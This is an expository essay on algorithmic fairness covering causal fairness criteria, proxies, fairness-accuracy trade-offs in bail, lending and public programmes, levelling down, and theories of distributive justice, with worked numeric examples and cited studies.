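Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of race, but a college may think some influences legitimate. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race can affect its decisions along three paths:

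race → admission

race → opportunities → preparation → test score → admission

race → opportunities → test score → admission

The college might accept the path through preparation, since better-prepared students are more likely to graduate, but reject the last path, which represents things like access to test coaching. Path-specific fairness requires that the college would admit the same share of similar applicants if their race were changed along the rejected paths only.

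Suppose a score is the sum of preparation and coaching. An applicant has 60 points from preparation and 5 from coaching, while members of another race typically get 15 from coaching. Changing the applicant's race only along the path through coaching raises coaching to 15 but leaves preparation at 60, so the score rises from 65 to 75. If the college admits everyone with at least 70, it has rejected this applicant because of race in a way it considers illegitimate.

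Nilforoshan and colleagues studied how causal fairness criteria would affect college admissions. They simulated 100,000 applicants, including a group with fewer educational opportunities, and a college that wanted both more graduates and more students from that group. For each criterion they tested, they found the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the disadvantaged group.

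They proved that this result is typical for most of these criteria. For almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that meets one of them is worse than some alternative by the standards of everyone involved, provided that people disagree only about how much diversity matters. One weaker criterion, which compares only what rejected applicants would have achieved, can avoid this result, though it does not in their example.

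Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness had a more extreme effect in the simulation, where the college had to give every applicant the same chance of admission. To see why, suppose the highest chance any applicant has is 90%. If that applicant's race were different, they might have had any test score, and each criterion requires their chance to equal the average chance of those possible counterparts. Nobody has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every counterpart, and therefore everyone in the other group, has exactly 90%. Everyone else in the first group must then have 90% too, because their counterparts all do. If the researchers added age, which race does not affect, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

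The argument fails if a change of race would add the same number of points to every applicant's score. The college could then use thresholds that differ by that number, much as the insurer subtracted 2 points from the liking for red cars. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently.

A defender of causal criteria could reply that the better policies generally use a separate threshold for each race, and that anyone who thinks this wrong in itself may accept fewer graduates and less diversity to avoid it. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a similar result for ordinary equal error rates, so causal criteria are not the only ones with these drawbacks. But the defender's reply does not justify a criterion that forces a college to ignore test scores altogether, which its supporters presumably did not want.

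### Whether race or sex can vary alone

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex while keeping other things fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny this. They discuss graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. In the usual causal diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, so an analyst can hold the department fixed to check for a direct effect.

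To do so, the analyst has to assume that one arrow can change while everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption on religion. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. If that arrow could change on its own, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. That is absurd, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not show how water behaves without that atom, because what remains is no longer water.

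They think sex as a social category is similar. Part of what it means to be a man in our society is that people steer men towards maths, which makes it, in their phrase, a "male-y thing". An analyst who asks how Berkeley would treat women if they chose maths as often as men is asking about a different category from the one that exists now.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer acts irrationally and perhaps wrongly, but the wrong is unlike sex discrimination. It would become similar if society started to treat people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics. So the social facts that a causal diagram separates from sex are the ones that make sex discrimination a special wrong. They do not conclude that every decision influenced by these facts is wrongful, since judging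 that also requires a moral theory of how people should treat the group.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that researchers can test for discrimination by changing the signals that reveal a person's race, without changing the person's race. In a well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs with stereotypically Black or white names, and the names affected how many employers called back. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black Americans but were not recognised as Black names by people in a survey. The name matters only because employers take it as a sign of race.

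This works even if race is a social construct. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2018) imagined a society where Non-Royals step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. As Weinberger points out, putting a cape on a Non-Royal and watching how others react is a good test of whether people treat the two groups differently, although studying capes would not explain why Royals have their status. Similarly, a dealer can measure how much authenticity adds to a painting's price by listing an original as a forgery, even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

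Weinberger admits that the method has limits. Academics restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, partly because he smiled so much. Clinton's sex may still have harmed her, because people read a smile differently in a man. A fair test would have to change the smile too, and then perhaps every other gesture. If there is no limit to the signals that must change, changing someone's sex is no different from changing everything about them.

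Signals of race are often harder to isolate in an algorithm's inputs than on a CV. An auditor can change the name on a loan application and see whether the score changes, but a tool that never uses names will pass this test. If the tool uses postcode, school and spending, the auditor has to decide which of these count as signals of race, and Weinberger sets aside indirect proxies such as postcodes as a more complicated case. The signal method therefore answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection for tests of an employer who recognises an applicant's race, but not for most algorithms that are not given race.

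The two sides agree on more than it seems. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that every test relies on a theory of what race is and a view of what treatment is fair. Weinberger also says that an analyst who holds qualifications fixed is making the moral assumption that employers may take them into account. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which imaginary worlds to compare with the real one.

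### Comparing matched people

The philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes using matching to avoid the conflict between the statistical criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would pair members of different groups who differ only in group membership, then check whether error rates and predictive values are equal among the matched people. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* cites this work as a sign that causal criteria may avoid some of the impossibility theorems.

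For example, a court flags everyone with a past conviction. In both groups, the police would rearrest 60% of people with a conviction and 20% of people without one. Group A has 800 people with convictions and 200 without, and group B has the reverse. Pairing people across the groups who have the same record leaves 400 people in each group, half of them with convictions.

| Measure | A, everyone | B, everyone | Matched people in either group |
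|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 52% | 28% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 320 of 480 = 67% | 80 of 720 = 11% | 80 of 240 = 33% |
| False negative rate | 40 of 520 = 8% | 160 of 280 = 57% | 40 of 160 = 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Matching makes the base rates equal, so the conflict disappears. It also drops 600 people from each group, including most of the 320 in group A whom the court wrongly flags. If group A's convictions result from heavier policing, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could object that the court's matching removes part of what it means to belong to that group.

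The choice of traits to match can also determine whether a tool passes the test. The bank that judged applicants by neighbourhood refused 400 of 580 minority applicants with good credit records (69%) and 100 of 820 majority applicants with equally good records (12%). Matching applicants by credit record reveals this gap. But "alike in everything except group membership", taken literally, requires matched applicants to live in the same neighbourhood too, in which case both get the same decision and the bank passes. Matching seems useful for checking whether a tool treats people differently when they share the traits that ought to matter, but someone must first specify those traits.

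### What makes a trait a proxy

A rule that forbids the use of race should presumably also forbid some substitutes for race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of what makes a trait a proxy. The accounts differ on whether a lender that uses postcodes, or a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of five women's colleges, is using a proxy.

| What makes a trait a proxy | Postcode for race | Women's college for sex |
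|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation | Yes, if housing is segregated enough | Depends on the direction of the correlation |
| Borrowed predictive power | No | Yes, if the college predicts only through sex |
| Origin in past injustice | Yes | Depends on why women attend these colleges |
| Intention | Only if the lender uses it to sort by race | Only if the employer uses it to sort by sex |

Correlation is easy to measure but hard to turn into a rule. Suppose 20 of 500 female applicants went to one of the five colleges. Nearly everyone from these colleges is a woman, yet 96% of the women went elsewhere. A rule has to specify whether both directions of prediction count and how strong the correlation must be. Ferrara offers a more thorough statistical test, which tries to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to their score. It can detect a model that favours a group on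 one feature and penalises it on another, even if the effects cancel out in the results. But even if the test predicts the group well, it does not show whether the features responsible are legitimate.

On the account based on borrowed predictive power, a trait is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. This explains what is wrong with marking down graduates of the women's colleges. If they did worse in the past only because women did, the algorithm is in effect using sex. However, postcodes would not count as a proxy for race, because they also reflect income and wealth. The word "only" makes the definition too narrow, since it would exclude even a trait that got nearly all its predictive power from race.

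The account based on past injustice handles postcodes better, because housing discrimination helps explain why they correlate with race. Its breadth is a problem, though, because past discrimination also affected wealth and incomes, and a lender that had to avoid every such trait might have little left to judge by. Johnson argues that a proxy in this explanatory sense need not correlate with the protected trait at all, which would widen the category further.

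Intention matters most when a person chooses the trait. The US Supreme Court relied on intention in 1979, when it declined to treat a preference for veterans as sex discrimination although almost all veterans were men. An algorithm that finds the women's colleges by itself has no such intention, so this account would clear it unless the employer knew and wanted the result. The account can also be too broad. Under it, a university that used postcodes to admit more Black students would be using a proxy, unless the account covers only intentions to harm.

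The best account probably depends on why a rule protects the trait. If the aim is to stop employers from acting on statistical differences between men and women, it matters whether a feature is predictive because it correlates with sex, and a hiring algorithm should not use attendance at a women's college. If the aim is to stop lenders from extending the effects of segregation, it matters how the correlation arose, and postcodes are suspect even when they also predict repayment for reasons unrelated to race. If race partly consists in facts such as where people live and how heavily the police watch them, a postcode is closer to a part of race than a proxy for it, and a lender that uses postcodes is not blind to race.

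## The trade-off between fairness and predictive performance

A lender that stops using postcodes because of their link to race may predict repayment less well. From cases like this, many people have concluded that developers have to pay for fairness with accuracy. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Once a developer has found the rule that does best on some measure, a fairness requirement cannot improve the result on that measure.
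- In practice, fairness requirements make the result much worse.
- Fairness and accurate prediction conflict in principle.

As a matter of logic, the best rule that meets a fairness requirement cannot outperform the best rule overall, because the requirement only removes rules from consideration. The same is true of any requirement, whether or not it concerns fairness. This does not show that the loss is large, or even that there is one, because the best rule overall may already meet the requirement.

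### One threshold or several

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* applies this reasoning to bail. The researchers weigh the violent crime a rule prevents against the harm of detaining people. As with the earlier threshold formula, the best rule detains everyone above a single level of risk and releases everyone else, regardless of race.

By this standard, a court with two thresholds could always do better. Suppose it detains white defendants with a risk above 10% and Black defendants with a risk above 20%. It could instead release a white defendant whose risk is 12% and detain a Black defendant whose risk is 18%. The number of detentions would stay the same, and the court would prevent 0.06 more crimes on average.

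Yet equal selection rates and equal false positive rates usually require a different risk threshold for each group. To detain 30% of each group with the least loss of predictive performance, a court would detain the riskiest 30% of each, and the cut-off usually falls at a different level of risk in each group. This can happen even when the groups have the same average risk, as in the example of the two rooms of coins.

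In 2017 the researchers estimated the trade-off using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They counted arrests for violent crime within two years. Their own risk model did not use race, and every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. The table compares three fairness requirements with a single threshold.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release |
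|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal selection rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold has its own drawback, which is unequal detention rates. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violent crime, the rates were 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants.

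Purves and Davis think that separate thresholds disadvantage all white defendants compared with Black defendants. They also point out that if a court raises only the threshold for Black defendants, some Black defendants go free and no white defendant is worse off than before. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because it benefits someone and harms nobody.

That description is accurate only if effects on defendants are all that matter. If the hypothetical court flagged only a quarter of its high scorers in group A, the police would rearrest 300 of the 375 extra people it released, so some of the harm would fall on victims of crime. The description also fails when the number of detention places is fixed, as in the Broward County estimates, because the court must then detain one more white defendant for every Black defendant it releases.

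### The best available combinations

A Pareto frontier shows how much accuracy a developer must give up for each gain in fairness. According to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, it consists of the models that cannot improve in either accuracy or fairness without getting worse in the other.

The made-up court is right about 86% of people and has false positive rates of 20% in group A and 5% in group B. If it has only its present scores to go on, it can narrow that gap in two ways. It can release high scorers in group A at random. To lower the false positive rate there by one percentage point, it must release 25 people, of whom the police would rearrest 20, so it makes 15 fewer correct decisions overall. Or it can flag low scorers in group B at random. Raising the rate there by one point takes between eight and nine people, nearly all of them wrongly flagged, and costs between seven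 and eight correct decisions. Flagging people in group B is therefore the cheaper method in terms of accuracy, and it produces this frontier:

| Gap in false positive rates | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 86.0% |
| 10 points | 84.1% |
| 5 points | 82.2% |
| None | 80.3% |

Closing the whole gap by releasing people in group A would leave the court with an accuracy of about 75%, well below the frontier.

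The ranking changes if the court cares about more than accuracy. Suppose it considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss. Releasing 25 high scorers in group A would then prevent five false alarms and cause 20 misses, which the court would weigh equally. It could therefore close the entire gap without doing worse by its own standard, even though its accuracy would fall by 11 percentage points. A frontier that measures performance by accuracy alone can overstate what such a court would give up for fairness.

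Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Algorithm Design* that the frontier's shape also depends on a property of the algorithm's inputs. They study how a designer could influence the result by making an input less detailed or banning it.

### How much fairness costs in practice

The Broward County estimates suggest a substantial trade-off, but a study of public programmes found almost none. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four cases in which there was not enough help for everyone who needed it. Government agencies were partners in three of them, and the fourth used public data.

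| Programme | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Properties at risk of serious violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils in El Salvador | 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out | Pupils who are old for their year and others |
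| Crowdfunding for American classrooms | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer schools and others |

The researchers judged fairness by the share of people in need whom the programme would reach in each group, which is one minus the false negative rate. Before any adjustment, this share was 50% higher for white people in the Kansas programme, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. They then chose a separate threshold for each group to equalise the shares without changing the total number of places. To imitate real use, they chose the thresholds using one set of cases and tested them on later ones.

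The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities. In all four cases, the share of selected people or projects that really needed help changed by no more than one percentage point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the adjustment reduced accuracy only slightly because places were scarce. When a programme can help only a few of the people who need it, those just below the threshold are often about as likely to need help as those just above it. If an agency moves 20 of its 500 places from people with a 60% chance of needing help to people with a 57% chance, it can expect to select 0.6 fewer people who need help. The loss grows as the thresholds move further apart, because the people who gain places then differ more in risk from those who lose them.

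The researchers expect fairness to reduce predictive performance more where resources are less scarce, or where the data predict much better for one group than for another. The contrast with Broward County fits this expectation, since the El Salvador model selected about 3% of pupils while the bail rules detained 30% of defendants. The bail study also tested different fairness requirements.

The two results are closer than they look, though, because the studies used different scales. Suppose a single threshold would detain 300 of 1,000 defendants, including 90 of the 150 who would commit a violent crime, leaving the other 60 free. If equal selection rates raised that 60 by 9%, to about 65, the share of detainees who would commit a violent crime would fall from 30% to about 28%. A loss of two percentage points sounds negligible, but here it corresponds to about five more violent crimes per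 1,000 defendants.

The newer experiments by Elzayn and Goldin also count against a simple trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because total unfairness tended to grow as accuracy fell. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are best seen as complements, although accuracy can still conflict with a particular fairness criterion.

The loss in predictive performance from imposing a fairness criterion varies with the criterion, the number of places and the quality of the data. Anyone who says that this loss is too large in a given case should have to measure it there.

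### Accuracy measured against a biased label

All of these estimates treat the labels as correct. In the earlier example of uneven policing, 300 of the 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but the police catch 200 of them in the first group and 100 in the second. Two hypothetical tools show how these missed cases affect measured accuracy.

| Tool | Flags in first group | Flags in second group | Accuracy in predicting rearrest | Accuracy in predicting reoffending |
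|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone who would be rearrested | 200 | 100 | 100% | 85% |
| Flags everyone who would reoffend | 300 | 300 | 85% | 100% |

The tool with equal selection rates is the better one, but an auditor who had only arrest records would report that it is 15 percentage points less accurate than the other.

Wick, Panda and Tristan demonstrated this reversal in *Unlocking Fairness*, using simulated data based on COMPAS. They generated true labels, distorted some of them to disadvantage one group, and trained models that enforced equal selection rates to different degrees. The fairer models were less accurate when measured against the distorted labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

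The simulation assumes that true labels do not depend on group membership. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem to assume the conclusion. They answer that the assumption allows fairness to improve accuracy but does not guarantee it, since a tool that flagged people at random would also be fair in this sense but would predict nothing. They say that their conclusions do not apply where the assumption is false.

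That condition matters because arrest records cannot show whether it holds. The police would also record 200 and 100 arrests if 200 people in one group and 100 in the other had reoffended and the police had caught them all. In that case, any tool that flagged the same share of both groups would be wrong about at least 100 people. A court needs evidence from outside the records, such as surveys of victims, to choose between these explanations.

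How well a fairness method works also depends on what is wrong with the data. Some labels may be false, or the sample may be unrepresentative even if every label is true. Most of the fairness methods that Wick and colleagues tested worked on data with false labels but failed when the sample was skewed. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisits their work and finds that reweighing, which changes how much each training example counts, corrects a skewed sample but not false labels.

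The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone goes further and calls the trade-off a myth in a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025). He argues that "accuracy" always means how well a model predicts a recorded variable that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. An employer wants good workers, but its data may show only whom it hired in the past. A model that departs from those records may predict past hiring less accurately but be better at finding good workers.

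Cofone also argues that fairness and accuracy cannot conflict, because several definitions of fairness already include accuracy. Equal error rates, for example, compare how accurate a tool is for each group. This argument fails because a tool can equalize its error rates by making more mistakes, as the made-up court would with its 120 extra flags in group B.

The argument about recorded variables is much better, and it applies directly to the estimates for Broward County, which used arrests for violent crime. Cofone cites a review of many studies which found that police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. If that is also true of violent crime in Broward County, the true loss from equalizing false positive rates was probably lower than 7%. But it was not necessarily zero, because equal rates correct for the bias exactly only if the bias accounts for the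 whole difference between the groups. Where researchers can find a better label, as in the health care study, using it is safer than relying on a fairness requirement to correct for a bad one.

A published companion article, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025), analyses COMPAS and makes the more cautious claim that fairness requirements do not necessarily make predictions of reoffending less accurate. It also finds that models such as COMPAS make the racial bias in the data worse, so departing from their predictions is not always a loss.

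### Richer information

Better evidence can make a tool more accurate without any fairness requirement. Whether it also makes the tool fairer depends on the criterion.

In *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello and Gong compare a doctor who diagnoses from a few symptoms with one who checks them all. In their computer simulation, giving an algorithm richer information, like the second doctor's, improved its accuracy. The reliability of its predictions also became more similar across groups, but its error rates did not. Di Bello and Gong conclude that equal error rates should have relatively little weight as a criterion of fairness.

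The made-up court shows how better information can widen the gap between two groups' false positive rates before perfect information closes it. With no information, the court might flag nobody, and both rates would be 0%. With its present tool, the rates are 20% and 5%. With perfect information, both would be 0% again.

*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proves that, in many settings, a model trained only to predict well will be calibrated within groups. It also proves that the closer the model's scores come to the best possible ones, the more they violate equal error rates and equal selection rates.

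Defenders of equal error rates need not accept Di Bello and Gong's conclusion, because a criterion can conflict with accuracy and still matter, as a right to privacy does. But the simulation shows that they cannot rely on better data to equalize error rates unless the data make prediction nearly perfect.

Richer information also has practical limits. With too few examples, a model that uses more features may learn patterns that hold in the sample but not for new people. Di Bello and Gong decline to recommend collecting extra data only about selected groups, since this could increase surveillance of people who are already marginalised.

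### What "No-Free-Fairness" proves

Three theorems support the claim that fairness and accuracy conflict in principle. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) traces unequal performance to the task, the amount of data and the type of model.

The theorem about the task concerns groups whose outcomes nobody can predict perfectly. Let r be the error in group B divided by the error in group A. If r is at most 1:

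overall error ≥ r × lowest possible error in A

Group A's error cannot fall below its minimum. Group B's error is r times group A's, so it cannot fall below r times that minimum. The overall error is an average of the two, weighted by population share, so it has the same lower limit if r is at most 1. If r is greater than 1, that limit must be multiplied by group B's share of the population.

In the made-up court, the tool is wrong about 20% of people in group A and 8% in group B. Suppose 20% is the lowest error rate possible for group A with the available evidence. If the court requires the same error rate in both groups, then r is 1 and the overall error rate must rise from 14% to at least 20%. Making 120 more mistakes in group B would raise it to exactly 20%.

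The conflict is real, but the theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It assumes the evidence is fixed, and better evidence about group A would lower the minimum. It also sets no useful limit on false positives alone, because a court can avoid them all by flagging nobody.

A second theorem covers tasks in which a perfect rule exists but the developer has limited data. A sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, so a model may learn little about them. Than proves that, for any learning method, there is some task on which the expected ratio between two groups' errors is at least one quarter. The ratio uses a minimum value for the second group's error to avoid dividing by a number near zero. The theorem seems to show only that no method can guarantee low error on every task. Than concludes that unequal performance is unavoidable,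 but equal errors would normally give a ratio of 1, which the theorem allows.

The remaining theorem concerns models that are too simple to represent a pattern found in one group. For example, the tool without access to race must give unstable housing the same weight for everyone, however much data it has. In such cases, a developer can improve both fairness and accuracy by choosing a more flexible model.

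### Searching among equally accurate models

A developer may also be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. Many models can be about equally accurate, as the COMPAS experiments on arbitrary decisions showed. Cofone reports that Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the least discriminatory of these models is hard to find, but that with some effort a developer can almost always find one that discriminates less than its original model.

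This matters in American law because a company may have to justify a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. A less discriminatory alternative that works equally well weakens that justification. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate*, President Trump announced in April 2025 that his administration would stop using this kind of liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department then repealed its regulations on it. American companies therefore have less reason to fear federal action if they do not search for less discriminatory alternatives.

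Two equally accurate tools can differ in whom their mistakes harm. Suppose the made-up court finds another tool that makes 70 wrong flags and 130 misses in group A, instead of 100 of each, and performs the same as the old one in group B. Accuracy is still 86%, and the gap in false positive rates between the groups shrinks from 15 points to 9, but the false negative rate in group A rises from 20% to 26%.

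The Kansas programme shows why such a search may not be enough. Rodolfa and colleagues trained many models of different types and compared their disparities between white and non-white people. Every model had a significant disparity, so choosing the fairest would not have solved the problem. Adjusting the thresholds nearly removed the disparity and reduced precision, the share of selected people who later returned to jail, by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

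The researchers also tried choosing the best model for each racial group and combining the results. This worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of the population. With so few examples, a model could look better on past data than it really was. The combined system then selected too few Hispanic people, and a disparity returned when the researchers tested it on later cases. When they resampled the data so that more than 20% of people were Hispanic, the method performed as well as the simpler one. Developers who try hundreds of models and keep the one with the smallest gap run a similar risk of choosing a model whose small gap was due to chance.

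Statistical tests can help distinguish a real improvement from chance. *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the frontier from limited data and to test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

There are also fewer equally good alternatives to find as models improve. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* proves that if a court knew everyone's exact risk and the risks were spread smoothly, only one rule would be best. Equally good alternatives exist largely because real models are imperfect in different ways. A developer near the frontier can still make small changes with almost no loss of predictive performance, but large reductions in a disparity will lower it.

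### Levelling down

Some ways of achieving equality make people worse off without helping anyone, such as adding 120 wrong flags in group B. The court could not identify 120 people who would stay out of trouble, but flagging 126 low scorers at random would have nearly the same effect. The next table compares this approach with collecting better evidence about group A, assuming the evidence would prevent 75 of the 100 wrong flags there without adding misses.

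| Measure | Present tool | 120 wrong flags in B | Better evidence about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly flagged in A | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| People wrongly flagged in B | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| False positive rates in A and B | 20% and 5% | 20% and 20% | 5% and 5% |
| False negative rates in A and B | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Positive predictive values in A and B | 80% and 80% | 80% and 50% | 94% and 80% |
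| Overall accuracy | 86% | 80% | 90% |

Both changes equalize error rates, so a regulator who checks only those rates cannot tell them apart. One change harms 120 people without helping anyone in group A. The other spares 75 people in group A, and its only harms are the cost and intrusion of collecting the evidence.

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, will reject the extra flags because they only add harm. Someone who gives priority to the worse off will also reject them, because this view gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and the extra flags benefit nobody.

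Egalitarians who think equality is good in itself face what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. Their view implies that the extra flags make the court better in one respect, even though they benefit nobody. Many people find that absurd. Egalitarians can accept this implication and reply that equality is only one value among several, so the harm to 120 people easily outweighs the gain. They can also deny that equal false positive rates are the kind of equality that matters.

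A more practical argument for sharing the burden is that group B, if it has more political influence, might demand a better tool once its members faced the same risk of wrongful detention as group A. The extra flags in group B would then eventually help group A. But this risks other people's liberty for an uncertain benefit, and the court could instead publish the unequal rates of wrongful detention.

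All three would welcome better evidence about group A if it were cheap enough. They disagree when the court has to choose whom to help. Suppose it has money for one project, which could prevent either 30 wrong flags in group A or 36 in group B. If each wrong flag does the same harm, the utilitarian chooses group B because more people benefit. The egalitarian who wants equal rates chooses group A, since that reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to 9, whereas helping group B would widen it to 19.5. Someone who gives priority to the worse off needs to know how badly off the people in each group are. If people in group A are poorer, and preventing a wrong flag there counts one and a half times as much, the 30 cases in group A count as 45, more than the 36 in group B.

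Such a weight is only a rough guide, because priority is owed to individuals rather than groups. A homeless defendant in group B may be worse off than almost everyone in group A, and comparing the groups' error rates would not reveal this.

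## Distributive justice and past injustice

Theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share benefits and burdens, could help in choosing between the statistical criteria. Each criterion requires equality among some set of people, such as everyone who would repay a loan. A theory of justice can explain why those people in particular should fare equally well.

### Three kinds of equal opportunity

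Formal equality of opportunity requires an employer to judge applicants only by their qualifications. The philosopher John Rawls thought justice also required fair equality of opportunity, meaning that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Luck egalitarians go further, because nobody chooses their talents either. They think it is fair for people to be worse off because of their own choices, but not because of bad luck.

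Suppose 100 people from rich families and 100 from poor families apply for jobs. In each group, 40 are talented and hard-working. All 40 from rich families are qualified, but only 20 of the 40 from poor families are, because the other 20 went to bad schools. An algorithm identifies the 60 qualified people without error, and the employer hires them.

This satisfies formal equality of opportunity, since the error rates are zero in both groups. A Rawlsian would also compare error rates, but would use talent and effort as the label. By that standard, the employer has hired all 40 of the people it should have hired from the rich group, but only half of those it should have hired from the poor group.

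The economist John Roemer developed a luck-egalitarian version of equality of opportunity that compares a person's effort with that of others from the same background. A poor applicant who studies six hours a week alongside a job may rank higher among poor applicants than a rich applicant who studies eight hours ranks among rich ones. Under this view, people with the same rank in their respective groups should fare equally well. If an employer hires the hardest-working 30% of each group, the groups have equal selection rates.

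The three theories therefore disagree mainly about the label. Employers can check qualifications, but nobody records natural talent, and effort is hard to measure. A Rawlsian auditor would probably have to assume that talent is equally common in both groups, and could not confirm this from the data.

### Equal prospects for equal claims

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose a principle that can be combined with many theories of justice. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, regardless of which socially important group they belong to:

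E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

Here U is the benefit or harm a person receives, and E is its average. The letter j stands for the feature that justifies unequal outcomes, such as need or effort, and g and g′ are two groups.

In their main example, a city gives cash to keep children in school. They assume that the money would ideally go to every child who would otherwise drop out and to nobody else. The benefit is then the cash, and the justifying feature is whether a child would drop out without it. The principle therefore requires equal error rates across races, meaning that children who would drop out must have the same chance of receiving cash whatever their race, and so must children who would stay.

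Equal error rates then conflict with equal predictive values, as with the hiring panel. If white children are less likely than Black children to drop out, a smaller share of the white children who receive cash will need it. Loi and colleagues admit that this may seem to favour white children but accept it because every alternative also has a counterintuitive result.

Other assumptions imply that fairness requires equal predictive values. Suppose a company advises amateur drivers on whether they can safely drive a racing car. If survival is the only benefit that counts, and only people the company advised to drive have a claim to it, the advice must be equally reliable for every group. Loi and colleagues concede that this moral view is unusual and that they chose it to illustrate the logic.

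The principle is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A lottery for the cash would satisfy it but waste much of the money. A possible variant would require doing the best for the worst-off group among people with equal claims, which would avoid levelling down.

The principle is hard to apply to the school programme if the cash works, because some children who would have dropped out will stay, and the records will make the payments to them look like mistakes. Loi and colleagues leave such effects aside. The principle also depends on the city's aim. If the city wanted to relieve poverty, family income would be the justifying feature, and the principle would no longer require equal error rates in predicting dropout. The city therefore has to settle the moral question of what justifies the payments before it can apply the principle.

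In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) denies that the right criterion varies in this way and argues that procedural fairness always requires equal predictive values. When a bank decides on a loan, it does not know who would repay, so it should estimate the risk of a mistake from all its evidence. That evidence includes the algorithm's flagging of the applicant, which the false positive rate does not take into account.

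Hinsch treats other concerns as matters of distributive justice. The burdens on individuals must be proportionate to what the tool achieves and fit into a just distribution across society. For example, a low credit rating caused by frequent moves may do far more damage to a low-paid worker than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch rejects a separate requirement of fairness to groups, because it implies that a group could be treated unfairly even if none of its members were.

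This division helps explain why a fair hiring procedure might still leave too few women in senior management. But the argument for a single criterion is less convincing. The bank that judged applicants by neighbourhood had equal predictive values, yet refused most creditworthy minority applicants. Hinsch also requires reasonable predictive success, so he could criticise the bank for predicting badly, but he could not tell from equal predictive values who suffered from its mistakes.

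### Rawls's principles and single algorithms

Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, economy and schools. In the hiring example, they are mainly grounds for criticizing the school system. They do not necessarily require an individual employer to hire people who lack the qualifications.

Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. A developer might apply it to a single model by maximising the benefit to whichever group gains least from that model. *Towards Just AI Systems* argues that doing this for every model can make the worst off in society worse off.

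Suppose a loan model can either give poor people 5 units of benefit and rich people 3, or give each group 4. A fixed hiring model gives poor people 1 unit and rich people 9. The loan model's developer chooses 4 units each because that raises the benefit to the group that gets less from the loan model from 3 to 4. Across both models, poor people then get 5 units instead of 6, while rich people get 13 instead of 12.

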